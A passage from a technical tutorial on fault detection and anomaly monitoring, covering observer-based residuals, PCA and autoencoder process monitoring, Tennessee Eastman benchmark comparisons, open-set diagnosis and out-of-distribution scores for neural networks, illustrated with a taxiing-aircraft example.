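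This method works for one fault at a time. If the actuator and a gyroscope fail together, all three residuals respond, and the pattern doesn't show which pair has failed. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) instead describes building one observer for each fault and treating all the other faults as disturbances to cancel. That can handle simultaneous faults, but Sheikhi and colleagues show that it needs at least as many sensors as faults. The aircraft has too few, with two gyroscopes and three possible faults.

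Small faults can also produce patterns that match no row in the table. Suppose gyroscope 1 develops a constant error of 0.3 degrees per second. The first residual shifts by 0.3. The third shifts by 0.3 for one sample and then by only 0.06, because the error appears in both $\omega_{t+1}$ and $0.8\,\omega_t$ and mostly cancels. The result is one clear alarm, but the table lists two for this fault. The engineer can conclude that a gyroscope has failed, but not which one.

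Willsky describes another way to isolate faults, the multiple-model method. It runs one Kalman filter for each hypothesis $H_i$, such as "healthy" or "actuator at half strength". Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each hypothesis according to how well its filter predicted the latest reading:

$$p_i(t) = \frac{p(y_t \mid H_i)\; p_i(t-1)}{\sum_j p(y_t \mid H_j)\; p_j(t-1)}$$

During a long healthy period, the probability of "half strength" falls almost to zero and would take a long time to recover after a real fault. Willsky therefore sets a lower limit on each probability, and found limits between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$ satisfactory. With a limit of $10^{-3}$ in the yaw-rate example, the probability of "half strength" would overtake that of "healthy" after four typical readings. This works only if the designer included a half-strength actuator among the hypotheses.

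### Cancelling the wind

As long as there is no fault, a good residual should stay at zero whatever the disturbance does, and it should move away from zero when a fault occurs. Sometimes an engineer can satisfy both conditions exactly.

Suppose a sideways accelerometer supplies a second residual, scaled so that its noise also has a standard deviation of 0.05. A gust of size $d$ and a change $f$ in the effective steering command affect the two residuals like this:

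$$r_{\text{yaw}} = 0.1\,d + 0.2\,f + \text{noise}$$
$$r_{\text{side}} = 0.3\,d + 0.1\,f + \text{noise}$$

The combination $3r_{\text{yaw}} - r_{\text{side}}$ equals $0.5f$ plus noise. The wind term cancels however hard the wind blows, so the engineer doesn't need to measure the wind or know anything about its statistics.

But this makes a weak actuator harder to detect on a calm day. If the two noises are independent, their combined standard deviation is 0.158. A half-strength actuator under a command of 1 shifts the residual by 0.25, which is 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 2 for the yaw residual alone. The detection rate at 1% false alarms therefore falls from 28% to 16%.

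An unknown input observer builds the same cancellation into the state estimate. *The Unknown Input Observer and its Advantages with Examples* (2015), which follows a scheme by Chen, Patton and Zhang, defines it as an observer whose estimation error approaches zero whatever the unknown inputs are. It adds a multiple of the latest readings to its internal state, $\hat{x} = z + Hy$. The designer chooses $H$ so that

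$$(I - HC)E = 0$$

which removes the disturbance from the equation for the estimation error. A fault remains visible if the same multiplication doesn't also remove $F$.

Such an $H$ exists only if $\text{rank}(CE) = \text{rank}(E)$, as *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) explains. Roughly, every independent disturbance must have its own direct effect on the sensors. The number of sensors is also a limit, because cancelling each disturbance uses up one combination of readings. A plant with two sensors and two independent disturbances has none left for detecting faults.

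The location of the disturbance also matters. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* points out that when a disturbance corrupts a single sensor, such as a gyroscope, the residual can cancel it exactly only by leaving that sensor out.

Cancelling the wind is useless if it also cancels the actuator fault, which would happen if steering affected the two residuals in the same 1:3 ratio as the wind. The taxiing aircraft has this problem with only one gyroscope, because it has no second reading to separate gusts from steering. Sheikhi and colleagues express the general requirement as a rank condition, under which the fault must be able to produce readings that no combination of states and disturbances could produce.

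### Trading sensitivity for robustness

When exact cancellation fails, designers look for a residual that responds strongly to faults and weakly to everything else. The H-minus/H-infinity criterion makes this precise. Let $G_{rf}$ and $G_{rd}$ be the transfer functions, or frequency-dependent gains, from fault to residual and from disturbance to residual. The designer chooses the filter that maximises

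$$\frac{\|G_{rf}\|_{-}}{\|G_{rd}\|_{\infty}} = \frac{\min_{\theta \in \Theta_f}\ \underline{\sigma}\big(G_{rf}(e^{j\theta})\big)}{\max_{\theta \in \Theta_d}\ \overline{\sigma}\big(G_{rd}(e^{j\theta})\big)}$$

where $\underline{\sigma}$ and $\overline{\sigma}$ are the smallest and largest gains at frequency $\theta$. The numerator is the response to the hardest fault to see, and the denominator is the response to the most troublesome disturbance. H-infinity control minimises the same kind of worst-case gain. The ratio matters because multiplying the residual by ten would amplify the fault and the disturbance equally.

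The frequency ranges $\Theta_f$ and $\Theta_d$ can decide the result. The table compares two residuals for the yaw-rate model, one that restarts each prediction from the latest gyroscope reading and one that runs the model on commands alone. It gives the gain of each for inputs that stay constant ("slow") and for inputs that change sign at every sample ("fast").

| Residual | Slow fault | Fast fault | Slow gust | Fast gust |
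|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts from each reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs on commands alone | 1 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.56 |

If faults and gusts can have any frequency, the first residual is better, with a ratio of 0.2 against 0.02 for the second. If the fault is slow and the gusts are fast, the second is much better, with a ratio of 1.8. In a steady turn, a weak actuator is a slow fault, but a steady side wind is a slow disturbance, and the second residual magnifies it five times. Knowing which faults are likely can help more than a cleverer filter. Sheikhi and colleagues cite work by Dong and colleagues that uses such knowledge by optimising a related measure over chosen frequencies.

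A strong correction in an observer pulls the estimate towards the readings, including readings from a faulty plant, so the estimate partly follows the fault and the residual stays small.

### Allowing for an imperfect model

No combination of readings can cancel every model error, because designers don't know all the errors and the errors change with operating conditions. Suppose the true steering gain is 0.22 instead of the model's 0.2. At a command of 1, the residual shifts by a harmless 0.02. At a command of 5, it shifts by 0.1, the same shift that the half-strength actuator caused at a command of 1. A healthy aircraft would then trigger the alarm on 28% of samples throughout the turn.

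An adaptive threshold rises when the model is less trustworthy:

$$|r_t| > 0.129 + 0.02\,|u_t|$$

The first number is the 1% threshold for noise alone, and the second allows for a 10% error in the steering gain. In the turn with a command of 5, this allowance cuts false alarms from 28% of samples to about 0.5%. The half-strength actuator is still easy to detect there because it shifts the residual by about 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.229. But the allowance makes the fault harder to detect when commands are small. At a command of 1, the detection rate falls from 28% to about 16%.

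Engineers can also learn the allowance from data. *FPGA Implementation of Robust Residual Generator* (2023) identifies the plant from recorded commands and readings, then adds the uncertainty of the identified parameters to the expected covariance of the residual. Parameter errors affect the residual more when commands and readings are large, so including this uncertainty has much the same effect as an adaptive threshold.

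A method by Mohajerin Esfahani and Lygeros, which Sheikhi and colleagues review, changes the filter instead of the threshold. The designer keeps a simple linear model and records how far the real plant, or a detailed simulator of it, deviates from that model when there are no faults. An optimiser then searches for the filter whose residual has the least energy on these recordings, while still cancelling the modelled disturbances and keeping the response to a fault above a fixed minimum. With recordings from several experiments, the designer can minimise either the average or the worst-case energy. The worst-case version resembles the min-max rule for training a robust learner.

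This method needs no examples of faults and little knowledge of what the linear model leaves out, but it depends on what the recordings cover. If the aircraft made only gentle turns during data collection, the optimiser had no data on the errors that appear in sharp turns. Sheikhi and colleagues stress that suppressing model error usually reduces sensitivity to faults, so the designer still has to balance false alarms against missed ones.

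### Sets instead of probabilities

Set-membership methods replace the probability distribution of the noise with a hard limit. They track every state that the plant could be in, given the model, the limits and the readings so far:

$$\mathcal{X}_{t+1} = \{Ax + Bu_t + w : x \in \mathcal{X}_t,\ w \in \mathcal{W}\} \cap \{x : y_{t+1} - Cx \in \mathcal{V}\}$$

The first part moves all the possible states forward one step, using every permitted value of $w$. The second part keeps only the states that match the new reading to within the sensor error allowed by $\mathcal{V}$. If no state remains, a healthy plant could not have produced the readings, and the detector raises an alarm.

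A healthy plant never causes a false alarm, provided that the model and the limits are correct. An alarm therefore proves that there is a fault, an error in the model or a disturbance beyond its limit. For the taxiing aircraft, an extreme gust might cause an alarm, and flagging it would be reasonable.

The method has no matching guarantee of detecting a fault. Suppose that bumps and gusts never change the yaw rate by more than 0.15 per step, three times their standard deviation. With a command of 1, the half-strength actuator pushes the reading outside the permitted range only about 16% of the time. Detection becomes certain when the fault shifts the reading by more than 0.3, the full width of the range, which requires a command above 3. Researchers use this idea in active diagnosis, where they search for commands that leave no overlap between the readings of a healthy plant and a faulty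 one.

With many state variables, the exact sets soon become too complicated to store. Engineers often replace them with zonotopes, symmetric shapes built by adding line segments together. The approximation must contain the true set, or the guarantee fails, but the larger it is, the more faults go undetected. Constrained zonotopes fit more closely but take more computation. *ZETA* (2025) is a software library for estimation and fault diagnosis with these shapes.

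The sets don't have to be very loose. *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (2021) finds all the linear models consistent with recorded data and a noise limit, then propagates the state through all of them. Its sets were comparable in size to the three-standard-deviation bounds of a Kalman filter built on an identified model. The method needs no noise statistics, but someone still has to supply the noise limit. The guarantee no longer holds if the limit is too small, and the detector rarely raises an alarm if the limit is too large.

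### Diagnosing a bad residual

Alarms in every manoeuvre suggest a poor model. With the 10% error in steering gain, for example, the residual is small on the straight and grows in every turn. Engineers can detect this pattern by plotting the residual against the command or by testing whether successive residuals are correlated. A weak actuator also produces a residual that grows with the command, so they should run these checks on an aircraft they know to be healthy.

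Doubling the standard deviation of the noise in the filter's model from 0.05 to 0.1 almost stops the alarms in the turn, but it also reduces detection of the half-strength actuator at a command of 1 from 28% to less than 0.1%. Correcting the steering gain would have removed the false alarms without that loss.

The only way to discover that a residual is insensitive to a fault is to introduce the fault deliberately, in a simulator or on a test stand, and check whether the residual responds. If it doesn't, the command may have been too small, the step that cancelled the wind may have cancelled the fault too, or the observer may be following the faulty readings too closely. Feedback can also mask a sensor fault, because the controller steers until the faulty reading matches its target, so the model must receive the actual commands as well as the readings. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*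 lists small faults, closed loops and changing operating states among the conditions that a diagnostic system has to handle, and a test on a large fault in steady motion covers none of them.

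## Learning normal behaviour from plant data

Every residual in the last section came from equations for the plant. Engineers can write such equations for an aircraft's steering, but a chemical plant may have fifty sensors, a dozen control loops that affect one another, and reactions that nobody has modelled accurately. Its operators usually have years of recorded readings, though. Data-driven monitoring learns from these readings how the sensors normally vary together, then flags new readings that don't fit that pattern.

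### Principal component monitoring

The standard linear method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of readings varies most. A PCA monitor works as follows:

1. Record the plant in normal operation. For each sensor, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so that every sensor counts equally. Call the standardised reading $z$.
2. Compute the correlation matrix of the recordings, then its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the readings along it.
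3. Keep the $a$ directions with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $P$. Engineers often keep enough of them to cover about 90% of the total variance.
4. For each new reading, compute the two statistics below, and raise an alarm if either exceeds its control limit.

$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{a} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i} \quad \text{with } t = P^\top z, \qquad\qquad Q = \lVert z - PP^\top z \rVert^2$$

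Hotelling's $T^2$ measures how far the reading is from the centre along the directions the engineer kept. $Q$, the squared prediction error, measures how far the reading is from its reconstruction using those directions. According to *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), $T^2$ monitors variation within the known operating bounds, while $Q$ reveals new events that break the usual correlations.

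Suppose a pressure and a flow, each scaled to unit variance, normally have a correlation of 0.95. Most of their variation is in the direction where they rise and fall together, which has variance 1.95. The direction where they move apart has variance 0.05. The engineer keeps only the first direction. If the pressure is then 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the flow is 1.5 below, neither reading is unusual on its own, since each sensor strays that far from its mean about 13% of the time. But the pair lies $3/\sqrt{2} = 2.12$ along the second direction, where the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.224$, so it is about 9.5 standard deviations out. $T^2$ is zero, but $Q$ is 4.5, well above its 1% limit of 0.33.

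By contrast, a reading of (3, 3) has a $Q$ of zero, because the correlation holds, but a $T^2$ of 9.2, above its limit of 6.63. The plant may simply be running faster than it ever did in the recordings.

The limit for $T^2$ comes from the chi-square distribution with $a$ degrees of freedom, which is accurate for Gaussian readings and a long recording. For $Q$, a common approximation is $g\chi^2_h$, a scaled chi-square variable with

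$$g = \frac{v}{2m}, \qquad h = \frac{2m^2}{v}$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of $Q$ in normal operation. In the example, $g$ is 0.05 and $h$ is 1, which gives $0.05 \times 6.63 = 0.33$. When the readings aren't Gaussian, engineers can take the 99th percentile of $Q$ on normal recordings that they held back from the fitting. A cruder rule sets the limit at the mean plus three standard deviations. That would flag 0.13% of samples from a bell curve, but $Q$ is skewed, and in this example the rule flags 2.2% of normal samples.

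The discarded direction is a parity relation that PCA has found without a model, since standardised pressure minus standardised flow is normally close to zero. Computing $T^2$ from both directions would also have caught the fault, with a value of 90. But with fifty sensors, the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and hard to estimate, so dividing by them makes $T^2$ unreliable.

The fault monitor in *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes through faults, uses a PCA model built from 3,040 samples of simulated normal operation, about 25 hours at two samples a minute. The samples include random disturbances and operation at 70% and 85% of full throughput, so that the monitor treats these conditions as normal. The model's 42 inputs are 34 measurements and eight controller outputs, which can reveal faults that feedback hides from the measurements. The monitor confirms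 a fault after three consecutive samples above a limit, which reduces false alarms but delays detection by at least a minute.

### Time lags, curves and one-class boundaries

Ordinary PCA compares readings taken at the same moment, while dynamic PCA adds earlier readings to each sample. For the taxiing aircraft, each sample becomes $(\omega_{t+1}, \omega_t, u_t)$ instead of $(\omega_t, u_t)$. The relation $\omega_{t+1} = 0.8\,\omega_t + 0.2\,u_t$ then appears as a direction with very little variance, provided the recorded commands varied enough. Adding earlier readings also makes the model larger. For example, 52 variables with two earlier readings of each give 156 inputs.

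Kernel PCA deals with curved relations. Flow through a valve rises roughly with the square root of the pressure drop, so normal readings lie along a curve. A straight line through them leaves a large $Q$ at both ends, even in a healthy plant. Kernel PCA maps the readings to many nonlinear features and does the linear analysis there. It never calculates the features directly. Instead, it compares each new reading with the training readings using a similarity function such as

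$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Computation therefore grows with the length of the recording. Someone also has to choose $\sigma$, and if it is too small, almost every new reading looks abnormal.

One-class classifiers skip the directions and learn a boundary around the normal readings. Support vector data description, for example, looks for the smallest ball that holds most of them:

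$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\ R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(z_i) - c \rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $c$ is the centre, $R$ the radius, $\phi$ an optional nonlinear mapping, and $C$ the penalty for leaving readings outside. Without the mapping, the method would miss the faulty reading in the pressure and flow example, because that reading is 2.1 from the centre and a ball around the mean that holds 99% of normal readings has a radius of 3.6. A kernel lets the boundary follow the narrow cloud of normal readings or form separate islands around several operating modes.

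### Autoencoders, and how they can hide a fault

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a reading into a short code and then approximately reconstructs the reading from that code. Engineers train it on normal recordings to minimise the average of $\lVert z - D(E(z)) \rVert^2$, where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. In operation, the squared error on each new reading replaces $Q$. An autoencoder with only linear layers finds the same subspace as PCA, so the usual nonlinear kind extends principal component monitoring from flat subspaces to curved surfaces.

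The error works as an alarm only if the network reconstructs faulty readings badly, and ordinary training does not ensure this. If the pressure and flow autoencoder has a code of two numbers, it can copy its input, so that the reading (1.5, −1.5) gives an error of zero. *NAE, Statistically* (2026), which applies autoencoders to particle physics, notes that copying is a trivial solution unless the code has fewer dimensions than the input. Even with a short code, a flexible decoder may accurately reconstruct readings that no healthy plant would produce.

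The same work uses a normalised autoencoder, which treats the reconstruction error as an energy $E_\theta(z)$ in a probability model $p_\theta(z) \propto e^{-E_\theta(z)}$. Training lowers the error on real data and raises it on samples drawn from the model, which tend to be points that the network reconstructs too easily. Drawing these samples slows training.

A more flexible model isn't necessarily more sensitive. *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) applied PCA and a more flexible model, an autoencoder, to data from an olefins plant. Both models' errors rose sharply during major events such as shutdown and start-up but responded weakly to minor instabilities.

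### Results on the Tennessee Eastman plant

Most comparisons of these methods use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper, and it turns four reactants into two products, recycling some of the material. In the version that *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes, the monitor receives 41 measurements and 11 manipulated variables every three minutes, and each test fault starts after eight hours. The simulator has 20, 21 or 28 faults, depending on the version.

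*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) notes that researchers widely regard faults 3, 9 and 15 as undetectable and usually leave them out. Faults 3 and 9 change the temperature of one feed, and fault 15 is a sticking cooling valve on the condenser. The paper reports a mean AUROC of about 0.77 for its own network across all 20 faults. If those three faults scored 0.5, the level of chance, leaving them out would raise the mean to 0.82 without any improvement in the detector.

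*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) left them out and compared five detectors on the other 17, each trained only on fault-free data. The simplest set limits at three standard deviations on each sensor. Another was an ensemble of linear regressions, each predicting one variable from all the others. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network for sequences, detected departures from the expected sequence of readings. The table gives accuracy, the percentage of all samples, normal and faulty, that the detector labelled correctly.

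| Fault | Sensor limits | Multi-scale PCA | Autoencoder | Linear ensemble | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: condenser cooling water temperature | 41.0 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
| 10: temperature of feed C | 49.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
| 11: reactor cooling water temperature | 72.3 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| 16: unknown | 42.7 | 29.5 | 25.8 | 65.4 | 19.7 |
| 17: unknown | 77.7 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
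| 19: unknown | 42.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 69.4 | 22.8 |
| 20: unknown | 51.1 | 46.9 | 45.4 | 67.7 | 67.2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 12, 13, 14, 18 | 81–87 | 79–86 | 80–86 | 93–100 | 94–99 |

The linear ensemble beat the autoencoder on every fault, and even the plain sensor limits did so on 16. The ensemble also beat the LSTM on 11 faults and tied with it on one. The LSTM won by less than three points on each of the others, whereas the ensemble won by 71 points on fault 5. Ammar Khodja and colleagues attribute the ensemble's results partly to its ability to detect deviations in specific sensors. That would explain its lead on fault 5, where the controllers probably bring most measurements back to normal and leave only a few relations disturbed.

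However, the losing scores look odd. Multi-scale PCA was only 8.9% accurate on fault 19. In the usual 48-hour test run, 160 of the 960 samples come before the fault, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 16.7% accurate. If these runs had the usual layout, multi-scale PCA must have raised false alarms on at least 47% of the normal samples. The losing methods may have had badly set thresholds, but Ammar Khodja and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rates needed to check. Their abstract also reports detection rates of 80% to 100% for the ensemble, but the ensemble's accuracy was between 65% and 70% on five of the 17 faults.

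Other comparisons favour nonlinear methods. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of the simulator together and put each fault into only one. PCA missed every fault, unlike the methods that allow for curved structure. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) found that its own autoencoder, which also learns a graph of causal links between variables, was more accurate than the alternatives, especially on faults 9–11, 15–17 and 19–21, which include two of the supposedly undetectable faults.

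Outside this plant, *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (2026) reports that classical methods were competitive with its autoencoder on a public turning dataset, and that results varied widely between test splits. So deep methods don't reliably beat a linear baseline, and basic PCA alone may be too weak a comparison for a new network. It is also unclear how well any of these rankings hold in real plants. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) argues that simulators don't capture the noise and irregular faults of industrial plants, and it tests deep detectors on data from a pilot-scale distillation unit instead.

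### Faults missing from the training labels

If operators have labelled examples of past faults, they can train a classifier to identify the type of fault. Ammar Khodja and colleagues reached 91% accuracy with a random forest, which takes a majority vote among decision trees, and 98.8% with a bidirectional LSTM. The bidirectional network processes each window of data forwards and backwards, so in operation it cannot produce a result until the window is complete.

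These accuracies apply only to the types of fault in the classifier's training data. An ordinary classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the classes it was trained on. Suppose those classes are "sticking valve", "feed loss" and "normal", and a blocked pump produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. With no class for a blocked pump, the usual softmax formula gives a 94% probability of a sticking valve, so operators would inspect a working valve.

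Open-set fault diagnosis adds the answer "unknown fault", much like a reject option. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, designed a version for plants with several operating modes. Modes complicate the problem because the same fault can look quite different when the plant is making another product. Their method works in five steps:

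1. A neural network turns a window of readings into a feature vector and predicts a known state, such as "normal" or "fault 2".
2. During training, a clustering algorithm splits the feature vectors for each state into as many groups as there are modes. It doesn't need to know which sample came from which mode.
3. In operation, the method finds the nearest group within the predicted state and measures the distance $d$ to its centre, allowing for the group's shape.
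4. It converts $d$ into a rejection probability, $q = 1 - \exp\!\big[-((d-\tau)/\lambda)^{\kappa}\big]$, using a Weibull distribution fitted to the largest distances in the training data.
5. If $q$ exceeds a threshold, the answer is "unknown fault".

For each of 18 tasks on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, Li and colleagues trained the network on normal operation and 12 faults in two modes, then tested it with an additional fault type. They compared it with six methods, most of them from image recognition, and ran similar tests on a simulated stirred-tank reactor and a physical temperature-control rig.

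| Test | Li and colleagues | Best average among the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman, 18 tasks | 98.0% | 82.9% |
| Stirred-tank reactor, 6 tasks | 98.2% | 70.7% |
| Physical rig, 2 tasks | 99.7% | 99.5% |

On the Tennessee Eastman tasks, all seven methods wrongly rejected only 1% to 2% of known states. On average, the new method mistook 1.3% of unknown faults for known states, while each of the other six mistook more than half. The normal samples came from both modes, so the low rejection rate also means that the new method rarely mistook a familiar change of mode for a new fault.

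But every test used the same two modes as the training data, and the engineers had to specify the number of modes. If a healthy plant entered a third mode, the method would probably report an unknown fault. Ammar Khodja and colleagues expect this kind of problem on research pilot plants, where staff deliberately keep changing the operating conditions.

Training on more modes can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a flow is normally 10 units for one product and 20 for another, and the plant spends equal time on each. The mean is 15, so $T^2$ for the flow is zero at 15, a value the plant never runs at. A more flexible model can avoid that error and still miss an unplanned switch from one product to the other, because it has learned that both are normal. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this a "blind spot" and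 demonstrates it with three Tennessee Eastman modes. To detect such a switch, the monitor needs a signal for which product the plant is supposed to be making.

### From an alarm to a cause

After an alarm, operators want to know where to look. A contribution plot shows how much each variable added to the statistic. With $e = z - PP^\top z$, the contributions of variable $j$ are

$$c_j^{Q} = e_j^2, \qquad c_j^{T^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{a} \frac{t_i}{\lambda_i}\, p_{ji}\, z_j$$

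and the contributions add up to $Q$ and $T^2$. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) gives each contribution its own limit, so that a variable which normally contributes a lot doesn't automatically get the blame.

Contributions can mislead because the reconstruction spreads an error across correlated variables. Suppose the pressure sensor reads 3 standard deviations too high while flow is at its mean. PCA reconstructs (3, 0) as (1.5, 1.5), so pressure and flow each contribute 2.25 to $Q$, and the plot doesn't show which sensor is broken. With a third sensor that is equally correlated with the other two, PCA reconstructs (3, 0, 0) as (1, 1, 1), and the contributions become 4, 1 and 1, with the largest from the broken pressure sensor.

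A large contribution may also come from a controller's reaction to a fault. In an example by Ammar Khodja and colleagues, the cooling water to the reactor has changed temperature, and the flow of that water makes by far the largest contribution. An operator who knows the plant would realise that the controller had probably changed the flow to compensate, but someone relying only on the plot might replace the valve unnecessarily.

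One alternative is to look for changed relations between variables instead of unusual values. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) learns how variables influence one another and ranks the influences that a fault has altered. When a reactor cooling valve was sticking, the top-ranked link was between cooling water flow and reactor temperature. When the composition of a feed changed, the method found disturbed links around that feed, including one with the flow of reactant A. Other researchers often name that flow as the root cause, although it changes because the controller is compensating. These two case studies don't show how often the method would pick the right link.

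*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) inserted faults into 31,500 groups of truck data, and 80% of these groups raised an alarm. Among those that did, an autoencoder's reconstruction identified the faulty sensor 85.7% of the time. Another model issued a diagnosis only when the evidence was strong enough. It diagnosed 63.1% of the faulty groups, and 91.8% of those diagnoses were correct, so about 58% of all the faults were correctly diagnosed. It also diagnosed faults in 3% of the healthy groups.

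## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is to a neural network

The monitors in the last section worked on a few dozen sensor readings. One camera image from the taxiing aircraft contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and most changes in them, such as those caused by a passing cloud's shadow, do not affect steering. Researchers therefore usually judge whether an image is unfamiliar by looking at what a trained network computes from it.

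An image classifier turns the pixels into hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. Its last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A detector can compute its score from the outputs, the features or a separate model of the images. In every formula below, a higher score means a less familiar input.

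### Scores from the outputs

The simplest score is based on maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. With $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$,

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The energy score uses the same logits but never divides by their total:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Both work on a finished classifier, with no retraining and almost no extra computation. They can disagree, as three made-up images show:

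| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | −5.01 |
| (10, 5, 5) | 0.987 | −10.01 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.500 | −10.69 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change its output. Energy also depends on their overall level. Unfamiliar images often contain few of the patterns that the network learned to recognise, which keeps all the logits low, so the first image is the least familiar by energy. The third image, which might be a photo of a cat and a dog, is the most suspicious of the three by softmax confidence but the least suspicious by energy.

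Neither score helps when the network represents an unfamiliar image much as it represents images of one class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

The taxiing aircraft's network outputs a distance from the centreline rather than class probabilities, so its builders would need one of the other scores.

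### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features $h$ are from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, allowing for how much the features normally vary:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c\ (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

This is the same calculation as the normalised residual of a Kalman filter, with class averages in place of a prediction. It requires the training images' features and class labels. A version without labels uses a single average for all the images.

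Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It scales every feature vector to length 1, written $\bar h$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

$$S_{\text{kNN}} = \lVert \bar h - \bar h_{(k)} \rVert$$

The detector has to store the training features and search them for every new image. It also tends to flag normal members of a scattered class, because they lie far from their neighbours.

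The Mahalanobis score relies on roughly Gaussian features, and its accuracy varies a lot between networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein trace this variation to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, and find that scaling the vectors to length 1 largely fixes the problem.

Irrelevant features are harder to deal with. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and snow shifts one of them by 4. A detector using only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.995. The Mahalanobis score adds up the squared deviations of all 100, and ordinary variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift, so its AUROC is about 0.77. The relative Mahalanobis score is meant to reduce this problem by subtracting the distance to the average of all training images, which cancels some of the variation that every class shares.

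### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately on the same task. If $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, then

$$H\big(\text{mean}_m\, p_m\big) = \text{mean}_m\, H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

Suppose two networks each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and their disagreement is zero, so the image is probably ambiguous. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the average prediction is the same, but all of its entropy comes from disagreement. For the taxiing aircraft, the builders could train five networks and use the spread of their position estimates as the score.

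Using several networks multiplies the computing time by the number of networks, and networks trained on the same clear-day images may all make the same mistake in snow. Li and colleagues also say that disagreement between networks shrinks as training data accumulate, whether or not the new input is familiar. When they estimated this kind of uncertainty for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. But they varied only the last, linear layer, whose parameters are tightly constrained by a large dataset. The effect may be weaker for whole networks, which can agree on every training image and still differ on other inputs.

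### Reconstruction and likelihood

Reconstruction error, $\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$, works on images as it does on plant data, and in both cases it can miss an outlier that the model reconstructs too well. Li and colleagues added noise to photographs of textures, then used a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise, to restore them. The model often restored them accurately, although it had been trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals.

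Generative models also offer a score that seems more principled, the negative log-likelihood $-\log p_\theta(x)$, but it can be lower for unfamiliar images than for the training images. In theory, a model of the training images should give them a high probability and everything else a low one. In 2018, however, Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photos of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

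In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026), a diffusion model's likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.09 on this pair. This means that a randomly chosen house number scored as more normal than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photo about 91% of the time.

One explanation is that samples from a distribution usually lie away from its most probable point. A crude model might treat the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image as independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ignoring a constant, its average log-likelihood is −0.5 per number on its own training images and −0.125 on images with half the contrast. Over a whole image, the low-contrast pictures score 1,152 higher on average, so practically all of them would be rated more normal than any training image. Fog lowers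 contrast, so a likelihood score could rate a foggy runway as more normal than a clear one.

Samples from the crude model almost all have a length close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. Information theorists call the region where samples concentrate the typical set. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, test for membership by comparing the slope of the log-likelihood with its curvature:

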